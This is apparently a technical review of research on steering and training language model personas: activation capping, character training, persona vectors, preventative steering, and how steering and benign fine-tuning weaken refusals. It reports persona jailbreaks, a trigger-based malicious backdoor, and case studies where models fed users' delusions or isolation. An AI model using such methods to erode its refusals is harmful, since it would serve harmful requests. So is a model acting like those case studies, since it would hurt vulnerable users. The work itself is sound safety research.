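Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. Lu and colleagues picked the layers and threshold using the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

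The evidence on long conversations comes from a handful of case studies. In one, Qwen's replies encouraged a user's growing belief that it was conscious, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In two others, users withdrew from everyone except the model. Qwen promised to be their constant companion, and Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping. The models' replies stayed supportive but hedged claims about consciousness, suggested contact with other people, and recognised signs of serious distress. Real users would have reacted to the changed replies, so a replay can't show how these conversations would have gone with capping.

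The effect of capping on harmless role-play is also unclear. A novelist may want the model to speak as a ghost, and a lower limit on the Assistant Axis restrains that role as well as a criminal one. In the broker example, the capped model still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is encouraging, but none of the four ability tests measures acting or fiction.

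### The same limit in other languages

A limit set on English text may not suit other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two English runs.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the model's default state in each language with the English threshold, and only English was above it. Capping would therefore change the model's normal behaviour in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. They didn't run capping, so it is unclear whether this would damage ordinary replies or make them safer.

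The direction seems to transfer better than the threshold. Yoo and colleagues combined a role-play jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages and added a multiple of the axis to the activations. The strongest steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one usually changed the rate by only about two percentage points.

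### Training a different default

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) aimed to replace the assistant's default character by training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

Each persona starts from a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease the user gently. In the first stage, *distillation*, a larger model answers prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answers them without it. Preference training then teaches the small model to favour the larger model's answers. In the second stage, *introspection*, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trains on them. Both stages use rank-64 LoRA, so the whole process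 is a low-rank weight update.

Maiya and colleagues compared a system prompt, activation steering, distillation alone and full character training. They used 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions meant to break the character. Two told the model to stop role-playing, two to drop any conversational style, and two to write neutrally. Another asked for whatever response felt most like the model itself, and the last asked it to sound like a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

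Maiya and colleagues then used a small text classifier, ModernBERT, to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each response. They had trained it on responses from all four methods without the added instructions. If a model went back to sounding like a generic assistant, the classifier would usually fail.

Personas from system prompts broke easily. Steered personas were much more stable on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest average scores, and full character training did better than distillation alone.

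In a second test, the model received a first reply written by its untrained version and was then asked to "tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply (F1 score, maximum 1) and how often another language model judged full character training more coherent than each alternative.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reply, distillation only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
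| Second reply, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt (%) | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| More coherent than steering (%) | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| More coherent than distillation only (%) | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

These scores reward some behaviour that a developer may not want. A sarcastic model that ignores a user's reasonable request for a neutral tone scores well for stability but badly for following instructions. Ideally, a model whose persona has safety-relevant values would change its tone on request and keep those values. The classifier can't separate tone from values because it only identifies the persona.

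Another experiment gives better evidence that the default itself had changed. Maiya and colleagues let each model choose between two traits to adopt, without naming its choice, and had another model infer the choice from the response. Repeating this 25,000 times produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to their new persona, even though the constitutions describe only what the character should be like.

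In Maiya and colleagues' results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. They nevertheless say that only the misaligned persona noticeably lowered general ability. Qwen's Winogrande score rose by more than ten points with both the flourishing and loving personas, and most of the other changes were small.

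### How strong was the steering baseline?

The steering in this comparison used fixed vectors. Maiya and colleagues sampled many responses to the prompt "please talk about anything", with and without the constitution in the system prompt, and took the main direction of difference between the activations. They added this direction at every layer in the middle three quarters of the model.

They complain that they had to tune the steering strengths by hand, to 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, whereas character training used the same procedure for every model. Part of this spread probably reflects the size of each model's activations. Lu and colleagues avoid that problem by scaling their steering vectors to the average length of the activations. Scaling wouldn't remove the need to choose a strength, though, and strong steering made some responses so exaggerated that they became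 nonsense.

This baseline was probably weaker than capping. It pushed every token by the same amount, even those already in character, which can cause this kind of exaggeration. A developer could instead set a lower limit along the sarcastic direction, at a value typical of sarcastic replies. Maiya and colleagues didn't test this, and *The Assistant Axis* doesn't compare capping with a fine-tuned model, so the two papers don't show whether character training works better than capping.

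Better vectors might also have narrowed the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte tested several kinds of vector on persona traits in Llama 3.1 8B. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, difference-of-means vectors scored 49.8 for showing the trait, while constant vectors trained to copy a prompted model's activations scored about 88. But when the steered text had to be as coherent as the prompted text, the trained vectors scored only about 50, compared with 95.7 for the prompt. Prompting therefore elicits a trait well when nobody attacks the prompt, though it was brittle under the eight instructions.

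### Persona vectors

The Assistant Axis measures closeness to one whole character, whereas each *persona vector*, a method Chen and others introduced in 2025, represents a single trait, such as malice or sycophancy. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make one. A developer prompts the model to answer a set of questions in a way that shows the trait, then in a way that shows its opposite, and uses another model to discard answers that don't fit. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers.

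The simplest use is monitoring, which leaves the model unchanged. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to act maliciously after a trigger. The paper reports that the model's activations moved sharply along the "evil" vector when the trigger worked, and stayed near their usual level when a plainly worded attack failed. A developer could use this measurement to flag conversations for review.

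A developer can also suppress the trait with ordinary fixed steering, by subtracting the vector while the model runs, but this can reduce the model's accuracy on facts it has learned. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts that were new to it. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting enough of the hallucination vector to bring hallucination back to its original level cut that accuracy to 37%.

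### Preventative steering

As an alternative, Chen and Arditi tested *preventative steering*, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. On the same task, it reduced hallucination to the original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. It also largely preserved general knowledge, whereas subtracting the vector at run time had damaged it.

Adding a malice vector during training can keep the model from becoming more malicious, as a simple example shows. Suppose the training examples fit best when the activation's component along the vector is 5, and the model's own component is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise that component by 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the component is already 5, so the weights don't need to change in this direction. When the developer removes the vector, the component returns to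 1. Adding 6 would overshoot, and training would lower the model's own component by 2, leaving it at −1 once the vector is removed.

Grant and colleagues found signs of both cases when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on intensely malicious answers. At low strengths, the vector made these answers easier to predict, as it should if it supplies what the weights would otherwise learn. Above a strength of about 0.75, the gradient changed sign and pushed the model away from malice. Training at a strength of 2 left the model's own activations further from malice than before, while training without the vector moved them towards it.

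The defence worked better at these higher strengths. The malice score was 91.7 out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 with a strength of 2 and 2.8 with a strength of 9. A random vector as long as the strength-2 vector gave almost no protection. The change in the gradient only partly explains the protection, because removing the gradient's component along the vector weakened the defence but did not eliminate it.

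Preventative steering can also block behaviour the developer wants the model to learn. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, the model used capitals 99% of the time after ordinary training. With a steering strength of 2, it used them about 51% of the time, and with stronger steering it almost never did. The method also reduced hallucination only a little in the same model, from a score of 99.3 to 86.0.

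A prompt can have a similar effect. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer prompts the model to show the bad trait during training and leaves the request out afterwards. Grant and colleagues found that this protected a normal model about as well as the vector at matched strengths. On a model that was already malicious, the vector lowered malice by 61 points compared with ordinary further training on malicious data, while a set of three prompts lowered it by less than one point. Single fixed prompts had a modest effect in other tests.

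Preventative steering needs no intervention at run time because its effect is in the weights. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that it can still change how a model responds to harmful requests.

### New characters and protected ones

Of these methods, only character training has been shown to give a model a new default character. The evidence is that the persona persists when the model is told to abandon it, and that the model's preferences change even among traits its constitution never mentions. The model could already be sarcastic or loving when prompted, so the training changed its default character more than it taught the model an unfamiliar one. Capping keeps the model from drifting away from its existing assistant persona, using an axis derived from activations the assistant already produces. Preventative steering protects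 an existing character while the model learns something else, though it can also weaken a bad trait left by earlier training.

Lu and colleagues followed conversations for many turns, but with a character the model already had. Maiya and colleagues trained new characters, but their longest test had two turns, so neither group tested whether a newly trained character lasts through a long conversation.

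Research on simulated people partly fills the gap. In *EduPersona* (2025), models with LoRA-trained student personas kept their traits through a ten-turn lesson after the persona prompt was no longer present. In the long public meetings simulated in *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuned speakers stayed recognisable more reliably than prompted ones. Average drift fell from 0.128 to 0.080, and fine-tuning helped in 12 of 18 comparisons.

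The training objective also matters. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning kept personas consistent at every conversation length tested, while models trained to imitate examples tended to drift. Imitating good replies may not teach a model to recover after a bad one. None of these three studies compares fine-tuning with capping, and a simulated pupil or council member doesn't face the same pressure as an assistant talking to someone in distress.

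### Learned prefixes

No one appears to have published a test of whether a learned prefix keeps a persona stable. The closest work is *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023), which concerns opinions. It used survey answers from 18,339 Americans to place each person in a 16-dimensional space, where people with similar views lie close together, and trained a small network to turn any point in this space into a prefix. Using these prefixes improved predictions of people's answers to multiple-choice questions by 57 to 77% over the best baseline.

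This shows that a prefix can give a model a fairly specific point of view, but the test had no conversation in which the persona could fade. There is some reason to expect it would fade. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that prompted personas weaken within a few turns as the model attends less to the system prompt, and a prefix competes with the text for attention in the same way. Training the prefix on long conversations might counter this, because its keys, unlike those of a written prompt, can be trained to keep receiving attention as the text grows.

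## Safety side effects and survival under further training

A vector meant to change one trait can also change how a model handles harmful requests. In the example with four requests, the model refuses the plainly worded burglary request because its refusal score is +1.0. Suppose a vector for an unrelated trait and a weak jailbreak each lower this score by 0.6. The model still refuses when only one is applied, because the score is +0.4, but it answers when both are applied, because the score falls to −0.2. A developer who tests the steered model only on plainly worded requests would miss the problem.

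### Vectors for unrelated traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion weights. They used difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of which targeted refusal. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, sent either unchanged or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates.

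Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points when combined with a jailbreak template. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. In one example with Qwen2.5 14B, the attack success rate was 4% without steering, 42% with self-awareness steering alone, and 80% with steering and a simple jailbreak.

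The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict how steering towards it affected safety. Sycophancy steering generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. The overlap between the steering vector v and the model's refusal direction r was a better predictor. Adding v at strength m changes an activation's component along r by m(r·v), so a vector that points away from r weakens refusal. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast attack success rose with m and compared this with the cosine similarity between v and r. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models but absent in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

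They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. A cosine similarity 0.1 lower was associated with 4 more points of attack success per unit of strength on Llama 2 7B, and 19 more on Qwen2.5 32B. But cosine similarity does not account for vector length, and a longer vector at the same angle pushes the activation further along r. Part of the trend may therefore reflect longer vectors in the larger models.

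The overlap also affected responses to harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points away from r, reduced false refusals. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards r, made the models refuse more in general, as a fixed refusal vector does. Jailbreaks became less successful, but false refusals increased sharply.

Subtracting the component along r from each steering vector reduced its average effect on attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. The reduction may be this small, despite the strong correlations, because a vector that points away from r may also point away from other directions that control refusal, and the subtraction leaves those components in place. Later layers could also turn what remains of the vector into a new shift along r.

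Vectors with an ordinary practical purpose can do similar damage. *Steering Externalities* describes one vector that reduces unnecessary refusals and another that makes models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Developers could build both from harmless data alone. On 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the compliance vector raised attack success on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The vectors changed the models' word probabilities most at the first few tokens of the response. A formatting vector can therefore replace the apology that would start a refusal with a piece of JSON, even if the vector represents nothing about harm.

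### Repairing the vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a direction to remove from the steering vector, instead of assuming that it is r. With b for this direction, scaled to length one, the repair is

v → v − b(b·v)

followed by rescaling to the original length of v. They call the method CAST, but it has nothing to do with Lee and colleagues' gate of the same name. It changes the vector once, before use, and the repaired vector is still a fixed one.

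Training adjusts b to make typical refusal words more likely on harmful prompts, under two constraints. On prompts that bring out the trait, the model's output must stay close to its output with the original vector. On harmless prompts, refusal words must not be more likely than without steering. Whenever b violates a constraint, training gives that constraint more weight.

Li and Kasneci repaired steering vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested the repaired vectors on harmful requests without a jailbreak, with three jailbreak templates used in training, and with three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives the average attack success across all these tests, with the worst single case in brackets.

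| Attack success (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The repair worked much better than removing the known refusal direction, including against the automated attacks. It also mostly preserved the traits. On average, the repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. The weakest result, about 75%, came from steering Qwen2.5 14B towards a trait rather than away from it.

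False refusals of everyday instructions barely changed. On the harmless XSTest questions, they rose by at most 4.2 points compared with the original vector and were never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the trait disappeared. In a test with the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success slightly further but cut the effect on the trait by more than half.

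They conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the trait. But the repair can also add a new component to the vector. For example, if v is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8), the repaired vector after rescaling is (0.8, −0.6), whose second entry was zero in v. Training could use this new component to make the model safer than it was without steering, which may be why attack success on the Qwen models fell below the unsteered level. The new component is unlikely to simply push the model towards refusal, because subtracting the repaired vectors instead of adding them also lowered attack success on those models.

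### Side effects of preventative steering

Preventative steering acts during fine-tuning, so any side effects end up in the weights. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy while steering at strengths from 0 to 3. They then removed the steering vector and measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains harmless ones.

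| Strength 0 → strength 3 (%) | Hallucination: HarmBench attack success | Sycophancy: HarmBench attack success | Sycophancy: unsafe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 8.5 → about 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 20 → 14 | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 48 → 48 | 42 → 59 |

Hallucination steering lowered attack success far more than it lowered hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering had left the models very easy to attack, possibly because the data taught them to answer every question, including ones they should decline. Steering seems mainly to have prevented this damage, so the drop in attack success probably makes the method look more protective than it is. With steering, HarmBench attack success approached zero on the Qwen models, but the 7B model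 still answered 25 to 30% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and the 14B model answered 37 to 43%.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects on HarmBench, and the direction of the effect differed between benchmarks. On Llama, for example, attack success rose on HarmBench, but the model answered fewer unsafe XSTest prompts. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the small changes may be noise. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, and the text stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only knowledge and coherence would not have noticed any of the changes in safety.

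### Refusal lost through fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in the models that Chhabra and colleagues repaired, but the size of this effect depends on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured it in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most were rank-16 LoRA updates trained on 1,600 examples. The table covers the seven models with a standard architecture, each trained three times on every dataset. It counts the training runs in which the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

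| Harmless training data | LoRA runs with a rise of at least 10 points |
|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 |
| Programming instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 of 21 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 of 21 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 of 21 |

Full fine-tuning weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals more than LoRA did. The model originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on the three instruction datasets, it answered 34 to 59% with LoRA and 54 to 84% with full fine-tuning. The largest increase, about 84 points, exceeds the 57-point maximum that Li and colleagues found with steering vectors, even though the requests to the fine-tuned model included no jailbreak. A developer can also switch off a harmful steering vector, whereas a fine-tuned model has to be modified again to repair it.

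Training on mathematics data can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, but Cao and colleagues found that the same model still refused almost all harmful requests after GSM8K training. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the discrepancy.

The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each original model's activations and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the response, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models that had lost refusals, compared with 87% in the others. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding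 that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different tokens.

A gate that classifies the request might therefore keep working after harmless fine-tuning, and could add a refusal vector when the model no longer refuses by itself. Cao and colleagues didn't test this. Their classifiers were also less accurate on requests from other sources, especially harmless requests written to look harmful, so the gate would still make mistakes.

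### How long run-time steering lasts

Steering at run time lasts only while the operator applies it, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without the vector gets the original behaviour. Even active steering can fail partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models towards content unrelated to the task. Llama 3.3 70B returned to the task in 3.8% of cases while the steering continued, and smaller models did so in less than 1%.

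The operator can often keep using the old vector after someone fine-tunes the model. Sinii and colleagues swapped their mathematics vectors between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model, and most swaps still improved accuracy. However, the best layer may change. Chhabra and colleagues cut one attack's success rate on the medical Llama 2 from 31% to 4% by writing the original model's refusal direction into the layer where they found refusal after fine-tuning. The rate fell only to 20% when they used the layer where they had found refusal in the original model.

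### Steering written into the weights

A developer who folds steering into the weights no longer has to apply it at run time, but later training can change those weights. Glass and colleagues tested whether such edits survive in their five chat models, using the edit that shortened answers and another that suppressed refusal. They trained every weight in the edited models further, either on example responses from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, or by reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring the responses. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests. A return to the original rate means the edit had stopped working.

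| Refusal rate (%) | Original | After the edit | After imitation training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

Imitation training restored much of the refusal, but the answers mostly stayed short, with their length fully restored only on SOLAR. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. About one in a thousand OpenOrca responses is a refusal, which counteracts the refusal edit, but few examples counteract the brevity edit. Both edits survived reinforcement learning almost completely. Reinforcement learning used different data and settings, so this result doesn't show that it generally preserves edits better than imitation training.

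The weights themselves had hardly moved back. For an edited matrix W and steering direction d, the row dᵀW records how strongly each entry of the matrix's input contributes to the output along d. Glass and colleagues compared the length of this row at each stage:

recovery = (length after training − length after the edit) / (original length − length after the edit)

A value of 100% would mean that the row had regained its full original length. The average was 0.4%, and no combination of model, edit and training exceeded 2%.

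A small change in the weights can still restore the whole behaviour. Suppose the row dᵀW is originally (10, 0) and a harmful request produces the input (0.1, 5). The matrix writes 10 × 0.1 + 0 × 5 = 1 along d, and the model refuses. The edit changes the row to (0, 0), so the matrix writes nothing along d and the model answers. If further training changes the row to (0, 0.2), the matrix again writes 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the refusal returns. The row has regained only 0.2/10, or 2%, of its original size, but this is enough because it now uses the second input component, which is much larger than the first.

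The measurements are consistent with this example. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, but these changes were nearly perpendicular to the original row. The model may also have learned to refuse through some direction other than d. Glass and colleagues favour that kind of explanation, but they didn't test whether d still controlled the recovered refusals. Fine-tuning normally changes weights by only a small fraction of their size, which makes the low recovery figure less surprising.

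These results may have more to do with refusal than with edits. The models had learned to refuse long before the edit, so a few examples could bring the behaviour back. Fine-tuning on data that reward answering would push against an edit that strengthens refusal. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes such an edit, a rank-one addition to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which made chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Whether it survives fine-tuning is an open question.

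The rare refusals in OpenOrca may be enough to protect refusal behaviour in unedited models too. When Glass and colleagues gave the original models the same imitation training, the average refusal rate rose from 90% to 94%. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, full fine-tuning on other instruction data severely weakened refusal, including in Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups tested. Differences in training settings could also explain the different results.

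### How LoRA safety training compares

No study appears to have put embedded steering and LoRA safety training through the same later fine-tuning. Indirect evidence suggests that safety training doesn't reliably last either. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) notes that later training for other abilities often undoes earlier safety fine-tuning. Ung and others had earlier found that models lost more safety when task training followed safety training than when it came first. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained their LoRA updates for refusal after the models had learned to reason, so their good results don't show that the refusals would survive further reasoning training.

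In principle, a merged LoRA update can fail in the same way as an edit. Later training can leave the product BA almost intact in the weights while other changes cancel its effect. A developer who saved the update separately could add it to the fine-tuned model again, but if BA is still there, this would double the update.

A more direct remedy is to repeat the safety training alongside each new task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Without safety examples, attacks succeeded more often after all three tasks than before training, on both models and in all six task orders. The size of the increase depended mostly on which task came last.

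They then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task, pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. Training on these responses lowered Mistral's attack success to 51 points below the original model's, but raised over-refusal by 53 points on harmless requests that sound dangerous. When they instead trained the model to keep its original word scores on the same examples, attack success fell by 5 points and over-refusal rose by 5, so this version mostly preserved the refusals the model already had.

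Measuring the refusal direction didn't reveal which model was safer. On Mistral, training on the responses rotated this direction further than matching the word scores did, yet led to fewer successful attacks. On Llama, most refusals survived even when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the direction they extracted from the trained model.
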